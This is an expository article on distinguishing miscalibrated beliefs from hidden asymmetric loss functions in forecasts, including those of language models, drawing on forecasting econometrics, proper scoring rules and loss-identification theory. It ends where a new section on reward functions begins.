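# Telling Miscalibration Apart from Hidden Asymmetric Objectives in Model Outputs

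## What a systematically skewed prediction can mean

Predictions whose errors lean in one direction may reflect miscalibration or a hidden asymmetric objective. For example, a flood office may issue far more warnings than there are floods because it misjudges rivers. Or it may judge rivers well but warn more often than the evidence warrants, because a missed flood is much worse than a false alarm. Better data can correct a mistaken belief, but a forecaster who already knows what the data show will change its forecasts only if the penalties for the two errors change.

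Economists have argued over these explanations for decades, mostly about professional forecasts of growth and inflation. The same question now arises for language models. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested 16 models and found that some lean optimistic in their probability estimates and others lean pessimistic, even among models from the same developer. An observer's ability to tell a wrong belief from a lopsided penalty depends on what they can see and change.

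### Forecasts, losses and beliefs

A point forecast is a single number, such as 2% growth next year. A probability forecast assigns a probability to an event, or spreads probability over the values a quantity might take. Choosing the best forecast requires a loss function, which is a rule that assigns a penalty to each pair of prediction and outcome. Squared error, a common choice, is symmetric because it penalizes a forecast that is one unit too high as much as one that is one unit too low. An asymmetric loss penalizes errors in one direction more than errors of the same size in the other.

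A forecaster who wants to minimize expected loss picks a number that depends on both their beliefs and the loss function. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) gives the standard results. The best forecast is the mean of the forecaster's distribution under squared error and the median under absolute error. If the loss rises linearly with the size of the error but more steeply on one side, the best forecast is some other quantile, meaning the value below which a certain share of the probability lies.

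The basic check on probability forecasts is whether they are calibrated, meaning that events given probability p happen a share p of the time. For example, it should rain on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. The usual summary measures add up the sizes of the gaps between forecast and observed frequencies but ignore their direction, so a forecaster who always errs upward can get the same score as one who errs both ways. Calibration also describes only outputs, so a forecaster with a wrong belief and one who adjusts the report of a sound belief both end up miscalibrated. We therefore need to distinguish belief errors from hidden asymmetric objectives. A belief error is a gap between the probability a system acts on and the probability its evidence supports. A hidden asymmetric objective is an unstated objective under which the best report differs from the honest one in a consistent direction.

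Telling miscalibration apart from a hidden asymmetric objective is an identification problem. An unknown, such as the ratio between two costs, is identified if only one value would fit an unlimited amount of data. Two explanations that predict the same data are observationally equivalent, and more data of the same kind cannot separate them. Forecast users routinely face this problem. *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality with Many Moments* (2023) points out that they often have to judge a government agency's forecasts without knowing the forecasters' loss function.

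### Why the best forecast can be biased

Predicting too high and predicting too low commonly have different costs. A shop that orders too little loses sales, while one that orders too much pays for storage. *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann, 2005) uses this example, along with policy makers who face different penalties for overshooting and undershooting a target. The formal treatment goes back to the econometrician Clive Granger. In *Prediction with a Generalized Cost of Error Function* (1969, reprinted 2001), he argued that costs in economics and management are frequently non-symmetric and that forecasters could allow for this by adding a constant bias term to the prediction. Under fairly general conditions, this term is zero when the cost function is symmetric.

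A small example makes the mechanism plain. Suppose that the evidence supports a normal distribution for some outcome, with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. Each unit of underprediction costs a, each unit of overprediction costs b, and b is 1.5 times a. Start from any forecast x and nudge it up a little. If the outcome lands below x, the nudge adds to the cost at rate b. If the outcome lands above x, the nudge saves at rate a. The best forecast is the point where these balance:

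b × P(outcome below x) = a × P(outcome above x)

so the probability of an outcome below x must equal a/(a + b), which is 1/2.5, or 0.4. Christoffersen and Diebold (1997), in *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, write the answer for the normal case as the mean plus the standard deviation times Φ⁻¹(a/(a + b)), where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into the matching point on the standard normal curve. Φ⁻¹(0.4) is about −0.25, and the best forecast is about 1.75.

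Call the person who reports it the cautious forecaster. The cautious forecaster has no false beliefs and has made no mistake, yet the outcome exceeds the forecast six times in ten and by a quarter of a unit on average. (The reward for all this is modest. With a set to 1, a report of 1.75 has an expected cost of about 0.97, against about 1.00 for a report of 2.)

A forecaster who has a symmetric loss and wrongly believes that the mean is 1.75 also reports 1.75. As long as the standard deviation stays at 1, the two forecasters always make the same forecasts and the same errors, so no statistic computed from those forecasts and errors can tell the two forecasters apart.

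If the standard deviation doubles, the cautious forecaster now reports about 1.49, because wider uncertainty makes large overpredictions more likely and calls for a larger allowance against them. The mistaken forecaster still reports 1.75, which it still believes is the mean. Christoffersen and Diebold's main lesson for economic data, where uncertainty rises and falls, is that the best amount of bias under asymmetric loss varies with that uncertainty.

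So far this looks like a workable test, and to a degree it is. Two complications stand in the way.

The shape of the penalty matters as well as its direction. The economist Hal Varian, writing about property assessment, introduced a loss that rises almost exponentially on one side of zero and almost linearly on the other, now known as linex. Zellner (1986), in *Biased Predictors, Rationality and the Evaluation of Forecasts*, explains that the best forecast under linex is the mean minus half the asymmetry parameter times the variance. With a parameter of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, the forecast is 1.75, as before. Doubling the standard deviation quadruples the variance, and so the allowance, which lowers the forecast to 1.00. A forecaster who follows Granger's simpler advice and keeps a constant allowance stays at 1.75, like the mistaken forecaster, although the belief behind the number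 is sound. A constant allowance also does poorly in calm periods. At a standard deviation of 0.1, its expected loss is about two and a half times that of reporting the plain mean.

The more serious complication is that the size of a belief error can vary with uncertainty. A forecaster with symmetric loss might interpret vague evidence pessimistically and believe the mean is about a quarter of a standard deviation below its true value. That forecaster would report 1.75 at a standard deviation of 1 and 1.49 at a standard deviation of 2, again exactly matching the cautious forecaster.

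| Forecaster | Report when standard deviation is 1 | Report when standard deviation is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sound belief, overprediction costs 1.5 times as much | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Sound belief, linex loss | 1.75 | 1.00 |
| Sound belief, constant allowance | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Symmetric loss, fixed belief error | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Symmetric loss, belief error that grows with uncertainty | 1.75 | 1.49 |

The gloomy reader is an example of a quite general construction. Christoffersen and Diebold observe that predicting under asymmetric loss is equivalent to predicting the mean of a transformed series, and they connect this to economic models in which people forecast from a distorted probability measure. Patton and Timmermann (2010), in *Generalized Forecast Errors, a Change of Measure, and Forecast Optimality*, found a change of probabilities under which forecasts made for other losses regain the usual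 properties of squared-error forecasts. An analyst can therefore redescribe an asymmetric penalty as an unusual set of beliefs. To rule out that redescription, the analyst needs independent information about the beliefs, or has to assume something about them.

### Unequal penalties that leave honesty intact

A loss that punishes errors in one direction more heavily pushes point forecasts of the kind above in the other direction. It does not always do this to probability forecasts, and an observer who assumes it does would see a distorting objective in many places where none exists.

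A proper scoring rule is a loss for probability reports whose expected value is lowest when the report equals the belief. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected loss. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) give the general theory in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* and note that asymmetric versions are easy to construct. Robert Winkler had already developed a family of asymmetric rules in *Evaluating Probabilities* (1994) and applied one to precipitation forecasts.

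Elliott, Ghanem and Krüger (2015), in *Forecasting Conditional Probabilities of Binary Outcomes under Misspecification*, list a convenient example of a very asymmetric scoring rule. Written as a loss, it assigns a report of p a loss of p if the event does not happen, and p − 1 − ln p if it does. Reporting 1% when the event happens gives a loss of about 3.62, while reporting 99% when it does not happen gives a loss of 0.99. Yet a forecaster who believes the chance is 30% minimizes expected loss by reporting 30%. The expected loss is then 0.361, compared with 0.375 for a report of 40% and 0.383 for a report of 20%.

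A rule that looks milder penalizes the squared error but triples the penalty when the event happens, so the penalty is 3(1 − p)² if it happens and p² if it does not. Under this rule, someone who believes the event has a 30% chance does best by reporting about 56%.

The two rules differ in how their penalties change with the reported probability p. Raising p slightly reduces the penalty if the event happens and increases it if the event does not. Honesty is optimal when the ratio of the reduction to the increase equals (1 − p)/p at every p, because only then do the two balance in expectation exactly where the report matches the belief. The asymmetric proper rule satisfies this condition. Under the tripled squared error, the ratio is three times too large at every p, so reporting a higher probability than one believes minimizes the expected penalty. Here, a hidden asymmetric objective means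 a loss that creates an incentive to misreport, as this one does, and not just any loss with unequal penalties.

Elliott and colleagues use the example of a coastal town facing a storm to show why someone might want an asymmetric rule that leaves reports honest. Fishermen who sail into a storm may lose their equipment or their lives, whereas those who stay ashore on a fine day lose only the catch. Restaurant owners worry more about false storm warnings, which leave them short of staff and customers. The cost ratio, meaning the cost of a missed event divided by the cost of a false alarm, might be 3 for a fisherman and one third for a restaurant owner. The fisherman should then stay ashore once the chance of a storm passes 25%, and the owner should cut staff only once it passes 75%. At 40%, the fisherman stays ashore and the owner calls in all the staff, although both are acting on the same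 honest forecast and neither holds a biased belief.

Every proper rule for a yes-or-no event is a weighted average over users like these, each with a different threshold. An asymmetric rule gives some of them more weight. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, plot the expected loss for a rule they tailored to a threshold of 25%. The curves are lopsided, but each has its lowest point at the true probability. Iacopini, Ravazzolo and Rossini (2020), in *Proper scoring rules for evaluating asymmetry in density forecasting*, designed a similar score for forecasts of whole distributions.

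The guarantee that a proper loss rewards honesty formally holds only for a forecaster who knows the target distribution with certainty, as Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025) point out in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*. This matters for any system that learns its forecasts from a loss, because real forecasts miss, and familiar proper losses penalise some errors more than others. For a normal target, the logarithmic loss penalises a forecast with half the true variance more than one with double, while the continuous ranked probability loss does the reverse. Errors in location mostly draw equal penalties in both directions, but for forecasts of Covid-19 deaths, whose distributions have a long upper tail, the logarithmic loss penalised upward shifts more than downward shifts of the same size.

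A proper loss can therefore skew the predictions of a model that is too simple to fit the truth. Elliott and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for yes-or-no events. The choice among proper rules makes no difference in large samples if the model is correct, but it can change a wrong model's probabilities and the decisions people base on them. This kind of skew is hard to classify because the loss helped to cause it, yet a forecaster with a better model would have had no reason to keep it.

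### Other causes of a lean

Predictions can be systematically skewed for reasons other than wrong beliefs or lopsided penalties. Zellner discusses Victor Zarnowitz's review of economic forecasts, in which almost all forecasters underestimated inflation and most overestimated real growth. He wrote that the skew might be peculiar to the period, irrational, or the result of deliberate and optimal bias, and that past errors alone cannot settle which.

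People often underrate chance as an explanation for skewed predictions. In the running example, the errors have an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 1, so after 20 independent forecasts the average is only about one standard error from zero. It would take around 60 forecasts for the same average to be two standard errors from zero.

A skewed prediction can also come from a forecaster whose beliefs are sound but who reports a different summary of them, such as the median instead of the mean. Surveys often ask for a "best prediction" without defining "best", and the mean, median and mode of a skewed distribution can be far apart. Gneiting simulated a volatile asset price whose median was less than half its mean. A forecaster with accurate beliefs and a symmetric absolute-error loss would report the median, and so would predict less than half the mean every day. In the same simulation,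 a "pessimist" who always predicted 0.05 had a slightly lower absolute error than a statistician who knew the true process and reported the mean. In practice the gaps may be smaller. Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2009), in *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters*, examined point predictions and probability distributions from the same people. They found that most point predictions were close to the centre of the forecaster's own distribution, and that those that weren't tended to give a more favourable view of the economy.

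Concern for reputation can also skew predictions. Analysts whose fees depend on how able they seem to clients may earn more if they don't report their private information frankly. This is an objective too, but the reward depends on what clients come to think, so a loss function fitted to the forecast errors would misdescribe it.

Forecasts can also change the outcomes they predict, as when a predicted shortage prompts orders that prevent it. The evidence may also be slanted. *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (2026) reports that adding English-language news raised language models' forecasts of Russian territorial gains, which could happen even to a reader who weighed every article correctly.

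### What the observer has to work with

An observer who sees only a prediction of 1.75 can't tell whether it is skewed. Comparing predictions with outcomes shows the skew. If the uncertainty also varies from case to case and the observer can measure it, the pattern of errors can be evidence against a fixed belief error, but not against one that grows with the uncertainty.

An observer learns much more by controlling the stakes. Suppose the observer announces that the penalties for overprediction and underprediction will now be equal. The cautious forecaster moves from 1.75 to 2. The mistaken forecaster and the gloomy reader of vague evidence do not change their predictions, because neither was responding to a penalty. This test works only if the announced stakes replace whatever stakes the forecaster had before. If a private penalty unknown to the observer survives the announcement, the cautious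 forecaster will look mistaken. An observer can also elicit a belief by asking for a probability apart from any decision, but the answer is still a report, and the same hidden objective may shape it.

A developer can inspect the data and loss used to train a machine forecaster, and can train a second system under a different loss to see whether the skew changes. Neither check is possible with a human forecaster. But the training loss may differ from the revealed loss, which is the loss that best explains the finished system's choices given its beliefs.

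## What theory says can be learned about a forecaster's loss function

In the previous section, a forecaster who interpreted ambiguous evidence pessimistically gave the same point forecasts as one with sound beliefs and an asymmetric loss function. Probability forecasts have the same problem. Most of the theory therefore addresses the narrower question of how much of a forecaster's loss function an observer can recover if they already know the forecaster's beliefs.

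### One report, two explanations

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q and reports a. Log loss, a standard loss for training classifiers, charges −ln a if the event happens and −ln(1 − a) if it does not. It is strictly proper, so a forecaster who faces it reports q. Now multiply the charge by a weight β when the event happens and by 1 − β when it does not. The expected loss becomes

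−βq ln a − (1 − β)(1 − q) ln(1 − a)

Setting the derivative with respect to a equal to zero gives βq/a = (1 − β)(1 − q)/(1 − a), or

a/(1 − a) = β/(1 − β) × q/(1 − q)

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. The best odds to report therefore equal the believed odds times β/(1 − β). With β = 0.9 the multiplier is 9, so a forecaster who believes the probability is 10% (odds of 1 to 9) does best by reporting 50% (even odds).

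Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022) prove in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning* that the multiplier is the same for any differentiable, strictly proper loss with these weights, not just log loss. They then invert the formula to recover probabilities from a pneumonia classifier whose weights they had set themselves. The multiplier also explains why the tripled squared error in the previous section turned a belief of 30% into a report of 56%, which is a change in odds from 3/7 to 9/7.

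An honest forecaster who faces no such weights may instead start from the wrong base rate. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing evidence are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is if the event is going to happen than if it is not. If the prior odds are nine times too high, the final odds are too, whatever the evidence. When the evidence supports 10%, this forecaster believes and reports 50%.

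The two forecasters agree everywhere else too. Both report about 8% where the evidence supports 1%, and both report 90% where it supports 50%. Outcomes cannot separate them, because one in ten of the events given 50% will happen in either case. Caplin and colleagues point out that a developer can get the same distortion by weighting the loss or by resampling the training data so that the event looks more common. They connect this to a 1984 book on classification trees by Breiman, Friedman, Olshen and Stone, which had already noted the equivalence between changing priors and changing the costs of mistakes. (In practice the two procedures can give different models, since each also affects what the model learns.)

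An observer who can intervene could tell both forecasters the true base rate. The honest one should then drop from 50% to 10%, while the other will stay at 50% because it already knew the base rate.

### Any distortion is optimal for some loss

The odds multiplier is one case of a general construction. Take any strictly proper loss ℓ(a, y), where a is the report and y the outcome, and any invertible rule c that turns beliefs into reports. Build a new loss that charges each report v whatever ℓ would have charged the belief behind it:

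new loss = ℓ(c⁻¹(v), y)

Because ℓ is strictly proper, a forecaster who believes q minimizes expected loss only when the number passed to ℓ is q. Under the new loss, that number is c⁻¹(v), so the unique best report is v = c(q) for any invertible c.

Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Composite Binary Losses*, study losses of this form for an unrelated reason. Many classifiers output a score on an arbitrary scale, and a "link function" translates between that scale and probabilities. In their terms, c is the link and the new loss is a composite loss.

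An underconfident forecaster might always report the midpoint between their belief and 50%, so that a belief of 10% becomes a report of 30%. Starting from squared error, the construction gives a loss proportional to the squared distance from 75% if the event happens and from 25% if it does not. Someone who believes 10% minimizes their expected loss by reporting 0.1 × 75% + 0.9 × 25%, which is also 30%. An analyst can therefore describe chronic underconfidence as optimal reporting under an unusual loss function.

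Most people would reasonably dismiss this loss because it penalizes a forecaster who is certain of an event for saying 100%. But that is a judgement about which objectives are plausible, and nothing in the reports supports it. It also doesn't rule out the weighted log loss from the earlier example, which multiplies the odds by nine, because under that loss a forecaster who is certain still does best by reporting 0% or 100%.

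If the loss is known, Reid and Williamson give a formula for the belief behind a report. It uses the rate at which the loss rises with the report if the event does not happen, and the rate at which it falls if the event does happen. The belief is the first rate divided by the sum of the two. At a report of 50% under weighted log loss with β = 0.9, the rates are 0.2 and 1.8, so the belief is 10%.

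Even when a forecaster optimizes perfectly and its beliefs are known, its reports don't fully determine its loss function. Reid and Williamson show that a composite loss has two separate parts, a link and a weight function that sets how heavily the loss penalizes a miss of a given size in different parts of the scale. The best report depends only on the link. An observer who somehow knew that a distortion came entirely from the loss could therefore infer the link from the reports, but would learn nothing about the weight function.

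### Stakes that depend on the outcome

Decision theorists know the same problem from the study of choices. Suppose someone picks the action x that maximizes expected utility, where p(s) is the probability they give to state s of the world and u(x, s) is the value of x in that state. For any other probabilities q(s) that rule out none of the same states,

Σ p(s) u(x, s) = Σ q(s) [p(s)/q(s)] u(x, s)

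The right-hand side describes a person with different beliefs, q, and with stakes rescaled by p/q in each state. This person ranks every action the same way as the person with beliefs p. Their rankings still match after new evidence, because Bayes' rule multiplies p(s) and q(s) by the same likelihoods. Rubin (1987) and Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1990) discussed this inseparability of beliefs and stakes.

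*Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) adapts a standard example. A man is paralysed by a neurological condition and may recover within the year. His wife is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If a dollar is worth the same to her in both cases, her indifference means she puts the chance of recovery at 90%. But she may value money more if he recovers and they can enjoy it together. If a dollar is worth six times as much to her when he recovers, the same indifference means she puts the chance at only 60%.

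The example goes back to letters between Robert Aumann and Leonard Savage, who founded much of the modern theory of subjective probability. Savage called the problem serious but wrote, "I am willing to live with it until something better comes along". The usual response is to assume that a dollar is worth the same in every state. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) explains that choices can show whether some description with constant stakes fits a person, but not that this description is the true one.

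*Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) treats as coherent the view that a "belief" is only a parameter in a model that predicts choices, with no further truth to find. It treats that view as unsatisfactory, however, when an analyst wants the belief for something other than predicting choices among the same options. Telling miscalibration from a hidden objective is one such purpose, because whether better data would change a forecaster's behaviour depends on which description is right.

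### What a yes-or-no forecast reveals

Suppose now that the observer does know the forecaster's probabilities. The simplest case is a warning that the forecaster either issues or withholds. If the event has probability p, a warning risks a false alarm and has expected cost (1 − p) × F, where F is the cost of a false alarm. Staying silent has expected cost p × M, where M is the cost of a missed event. Warning is at least as good when

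p ≥ F/(F + M) = 1/(1 + M/F)

The decision threshold is 1/(1 + M/F), where M/F is the cost ratio. A cost ratio of 3 gives a threshold of 25%, as with the fisherman in the previous section.

The threshold is also all that an observer can learn about the loss function. A full loss function has four numbers, because correct warnings and correct silences can carry losses or benefits too. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) shows that any such function is equivalent to one with a single free number, the threshold. Doubling every loss, for example, has no observable effect.

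How precisely the observer can locate the threshold depends on how many cases fall near it. If the forecaster stays silent at 20% and warns at 30%, the threshold lies in between, and more cases at 5% or 90% will not narrow it down. Laidlaw and Russell prove that finding the threshold to within ε takes on the order of 1/(dε) decisions, where d is the density of cases near the threshold. If probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, d is 1, and a precision of one percentage point takes roughly a hundred decisions. If cases near the threshold are ten times rarer, it takes roughly a thousand.

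When every case is clear-cut, d is zero and the observer learns nothing. Nobody would quarantine a traveller with a perfectly accurate negative test, so an observer can't learn from that decision how anyone weighs liberty against public health. The decision about a traveller with some symptoms and no test is far more informative. Laidlaw and Russell present this as surprising, because one might expect uncertainty to make preferences harder to infer.

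### When different losses always give the same forecast

*On the Recoverability of Forecasters' Preferences* (Lieli and Stinchcombe, 2012) gives the most general treatment. It assumes that the forecaster predicts a number, knows its probability distribution and minimizes expected loss. An observer sees the distribution and the forecast every time, for as long as needed. The paper requires only that the loss be continuous and that a forecaster who is certain of the outcome strictly prefer to predict it.

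They compare two relations between loss functions. Two losses are affine equivalent if one can turn the first into the second by multiplying it by a positive constant and adding an amount that depends only on the outcome. Two losses are forecast equivalent if they lead to the same best forecasts under every possible distribution. Affine equivalence always implies forecast equivalence, because a constant multiplier does not move the minimum and the forecaster can do nothing about a charge that depends only on the outcome. If forecast equivalence also implied affine equivalence, then enough data would reveal everything about the loss that matters for any decision. For yes-or-no events it does. (The formula for the threshold in their yes-or-no example has the cost ratio upside down relative to their own notation, apparently a slip. Their later work has it the right way up.)

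With more than two outcomes, the implication can fail. It fails for the cautious forecaster of the previous section, whose loss per unit of error was 1.5 times as large for overprediction as for underprediction, and who therefore reported the 0.4 quantile, 1.75. Lieli and Stinchcombe consider losses that replace the outcome y and the forecast x with φ(y) and φ(x), where φ is any continuous increasing function, and weight the difference between them by the same two rates. Because φ keeps values in the same order, the 0.4 quantile on the old scale is still the 0.4 quantile on the new one, so the best forecast stays the same.

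The penalties can change greatly. Let φ(y) = −e^(−y), which compresses high values and spreads out low ones. The penalty for underpredicting by one unit is now about 1.8 times the penalty for overpredicting by one unit, whatever the outcome. Overprediction still carries the larger penalty only for errors smaller than about 0.4. So one forecaster is penalized more for overprediction and the other for large underpredictions, yet both report 1.75 today and agree on every future forecast. In this family, an observer cannot even tell whether large overpredictions or large underpredictions are penalized more.

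A second example from Lieli and Stinchcombe needs only three possible outcomes, which could be no flood, a minor flood and a major flood. In this example, predicting one outcome when another occurs carries the same loss as the reverse mistake.

| Confusion | Cost to office A | Cost to office B |
|---|---|---|
| No flood and minor flood | 1 | 3 |
| Minor flood and major flood | 2 | 1 |
| No flood and major flood | 3 | 4 |

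Office A thinks that confusing minor and major floods is twice as bad as confusing minor floods with none, while Office B thinks it is a third as bad. Yet both offices do best to predict "no flood" when its probability is above one half, "major flood" when its probability is above one half, and "minor flood" otherwise. This means that both will always predict the median.

### How rare the exceptions are

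Lieli and Stinchcombe's central theorem is that such cases are exceptional. With three outcomes, there are six possible mistakes, each with its own cost. Only the relative sizes of the costs matter, so the observer has five quantities to find. Each probability distribution at which the forecaster is indifferent between two forecasts gives an equation linking the costs. For most cost tables, the observer can collect five independent equations and solve them for the relative costs.

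The two flood offices give only four equations. If no flood and a major flood each have probability one half, both offices are indifferent among all three forecasts. A minor flood then has zero probability, so the lines of indifference between forecasts meet exactly on the edge of the set of possible distributions, which removes one equation. Lieli and Stinchcombe call this a three-point boundary problem. A small change to the costs will usually move the meeting point off the edge and restore the missing equation.

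The argument extends to outcomes that vary continuously over a bounded range. Except for a set of losses that is "tiny" in two technical senses, any two losses that always produce the same forecasts are affine equivalent. The losses an observer can recover include squared error with weights that depend on the outcome, and asymmetric penalties that grow more than proportionally with the error.

The exceptional set is tiny in the same senses that the whole numbers are a tiny part of the number line, but it can still contain losses that people use often. It includes asymmetric absolute loss, where the penalty rises in a straight line on each side of zero error, which is one of the standard losses in the study of forecasts.

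The theorem also requires data from an enormous variety of distributions. Squared error and absolute error lead to the same forecast whenever the distribution is symmetric, so an observer who sees only symmetric distributions cannot tell them apart. To guarantee recovering every loss outside the exceptional set, Lieli and Stinchcombe use a sequence of distributions that comes arbitrarily close to every possible distribution, over every possible set of outcomes. They show that much of this variety is necessary, since the sequence must include, for instance, cases of near certainty at every value in the range.

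To identify a forecaster's loss function, an observer also needs the set of possible outcomes to vary. Lieli and Stinchcombe construct a family of losses, indexed by a number θ, under which the best forecast is the expected square of the outcome divided by the outcome's expected value. Since θ does not appear in that formula, ordinary forecasts contain no information about it. The observer can learn θ only when the possible outcomes have gaps between them and the forecaster has to choose one of them.

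Researchers who work with published forecasts avoid these demands by assuming a formula for the loss with one or two unknown parameters. Lieli and Stinchcombe note that an observer can then usually find d unknown parameters from d suitably different distributions. However, any error in the formula carries over to the estimates.

### Losses that share a mean

Forcing a forecaster to choose among possible outcomes turns out to be useful more widely. Lieli, Stinchcombe and Grolmusz (2019), in *Unrestricted and controlled identification of loss functions*, study the Bregman losses, a large family that includes squared error. Each member comes from a convex function φ and charges

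φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x)

for a forecast x and an outcome y. The best forecast is the mean under every one of them, so free forecasts cannot tell one from another.

The mean is often a value that cannot occur. The average roll of a die is 3.5, for example, so a forecaster who must name a face has to choose another number, and the best choice depends on which Bregman loss they have. Lieli and colleagues illustrate this with an exponential family of losses for a yes-or-no event. A forecaster with any loss in this family does best to report the probability they believe, but if they must answer yes or no, the probability at which they switch from no to yes depends on the loss. Lieli and colleagues' formula puts this threshold at about 58% for one setting of the family's parameter and 72% for another, so two forecasters who both report 65% could give opposite answers. Stock analysts face a similar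 restriction when they must choose among "buy", "hold" and "sell".

The asymmetric scoring rules in the previous section leave probability reports honest, so their asymmetry doesn't show in those reports. It shows once the forecaster has to commit.

Forbidding impossible forecasts does not help distinguish losses that share a quantile. At least one value of any quantile is always a possible outcome, so the forecaster can still report it. Lieli and colleagues prove that these losses remain indistinguishable as long as the forecaster may name any outcome that could occur. They note that forbidding some possible outcomes as well would reveal more, but that restriction is harder to justify.

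Lieli and colleagues also show that the ambiguity matters in practice. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann had estimated asymmetry from published budget forecasts by assuming penalties that rise linearly with the size of the error. Lieli and colleagues repeated the exercise on International Monetary Fund forecasts of the French budget deficit for 1980–2000, using several stretched scales for the deficit. The estimated quantile ranged from 0.33 to 0.46, and they could not reject 0.5 at the 5% level on any scale. The same estimates are compatible with losses that are asymmetric in either direction. An analyst can single out the linear penalty only if the loss from an error depends on its size and not on the level of the deficit, which has to be argued on economic grounds.

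### When the forecaster knows more than the observer

Observers rarely see everything a forecaster sees. For example, a flood office may have a gauge reading that never appears in its published record. Lieli and Stinchcombe prove that, for yes-or-no forecasts, an observer with this partial information can narrow the forecaster's threshold to a range, rather than the single value that full information would give.

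Take a group of days that look alike to the observer. Let p be the share of them with floods and Q the share with warnings. The office warned only when its own probability was at least the threshold t, so floods must follow at least a share t of the warnings. Floods after warnings make up at least tQ of all days, which cannot exceed p. So t is at most p/Q. On the days without a warning the office's probability was below t, so floods on those days make up at most t(1 − Q) of the total. Even if every single warning preceded a flood, p could not exceed Q + t(1 − Q). Putting the two together,

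(p − Q)/(1 − Q) ≤ t ≤ p/Q

Suppose that one river floods on 10% of stormy days and the office issues warnings for it on 40% of stormy days. The threshold can be at most 25%, so the cost ratio is at least 3. Another river floods on 50% of stormy days, and the office again warns on 40%. The threshold must then be at least one sixth, so the cost ratio is at most 5. If the office applies the same threshold to both rivers, an observer can infer without seeing any gauge readings that its cost ratio lies between 3 and 5.

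When warnings are exactly as common as floods, the range runs from 0 to 1 and excludes nothing. The method works best when the observer can compare many groups with different shares of warnings and floods. With enough variety, the range may shrink to a single point.

For forecasts of a continuous quantity, Lieli and Stinchcombe only sketch an approach. If the loss is smooth, a small change to the best forecast does not change the expected loss. That stays true on average when the observer knows less than the forecaster, so the observer can use public information alone to look for losses that satisfy the condition. They leave open how many losses this would rule out.

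### Which loss, or which belief?

All these results assume that the forecaster's beliefs are sound. Lieli and Stinchcombe let the observer see the distribution that the forecaster uses, and in their leading example the forecaster knows the true distribution perfectly. Lieli and colleagues call this setup "a best-case scenario". The assumption is still needed when the forecaster has private information, because the bounds on the flood office's threshold hold only if floods follow at least a share t of its warnings. Laidlaw and Russell also assume that both the decision-maker and the observer know the true distribution. An observer can therefore use the theorems to learn which loss function a competent forecaster has, but not to find out whether the forecaster is competent.

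If the assumption is false, the analysis will often still produce an answer. Suppose an office starts to warn when the evidence supports a 25% chance of a flood, or odds of 1/3. Let R be its cost ratio and k the factor by which its believed odds exceed the odds that the evidence supports. The office warns when its believed odds reach 1/R, which happens when the odds that the evidence supports reach 1/(kR). The threshold therefore shows that kR is 3, but it doesn't determine k or R separately.

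| Cost ratio | Believed odds | Evidence at which the office warns |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Correct | 25% |
| 1 | Three times too high | 25% |
| 6 | Half as high as they should be | 25% |
| 1/3 | Nine times too high | 25% |

An observer who assumes that the offices' beliefs are sound will report a cost ratio of 3 for all four, even though the last office minds false alarms three times as much as missed floods. The observer can't detect this error from the data, because each office's behavior is perfectly consistent.

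Some belief errors show up in a forecaster's decisions. An office that warns when the evidence supports a 20% chance of an event, then stays silent the next day when it supports 30%, is not applying a single threshold. But this inconsistency rules out only the combination of sound beliefs, consistent optimization and a fixed ratio between the losses from misses and false alarms. The office might have misread the evidence, or it might have had more to lose on the first day.

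Laidlaw and Russell partly relax the assumption of competence. They consider a decision-maker who can use only a limited class of rules, such as a doctor who ignores one of the test results when deciding whether to treat a heart attack. If the observer knows the class, they can still recover the cost ratio from decisions under uncertainty. This can be possible even when the observer knows only that the class belongs to some larger family, provided that the family satisfies a smoothness condition. The model covers people who overlook information, but not people who are wrong about frequencies, such as a doctor who believes that heart attacks are three times as common as they are. This is because it assumes that the doctor picks the rule within the limited class that works best for the actual patients.

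To separate k from R, the observer needs another source of information about beliefs. Tsakas surveys the methods decision theorists have proposed. One is to raise the monetary stakes until they outweigh any private stakes a person may have, which requires a very large budget or hypothetical questions. Others rely on situations in which people can influence the outcome, or on how their choices change when the observer gives them different information.

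Tsakas's own method uses bets on a side event. Suppose the paralysed man enters a drug trial without knowing it, and his wife learns only that he has a 50% chance of getting the drug rather than a placebo. She cares a great deal about whether he recovers, but once that is settled, she has no reason to care which pill he took. So the observer offers her one set of bets on which pill he took that counts only if he recovers, and another that counts only if he does not. Within each set, a dollar always has the same value to her, so her choices reveal her probabilities in the ordinary way.

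Suppose she gives a 60% chance that he had the drug if he recovers and a 20% chance if he does not. Her overall probability that he recovers, r, must be consistent with the 50% chance of getting the drug, so 0.6r + 0.2(1 − r) = 0.5 and r is 75%. This means she puts his chances of recovery at 90% with the drug and 60% with the placebo. The 60% is what she would have believed without the trial. Given that belief, her indifference about the insurance implies that she values a dollar six times as much if he recovers as if he does not. The observer now knows both her belief and her stakes, and can ask a doctor whether 60% is sensible.

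Tsakas compares the side event to an instrumental variable, which economists use to separate cause from correlation. Both replace an assumption that is hard to defend with one that is easier to defend. Here the observer has to assume only that the wife is indifferent to the pill once she knows her husband's health, not that she is indifferent to his health. She would not be indifferent to the pill if it had serious side effects. The method also fails if the side event is unrelated to the outcome, because her two conditional probabilities would then be equal and r would drop out of the equation. The observer must also be able to offer the forecaster new bets, which is impossible when working from an archive of old forecasts.

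## Why observed behaviour does not fix a reward function

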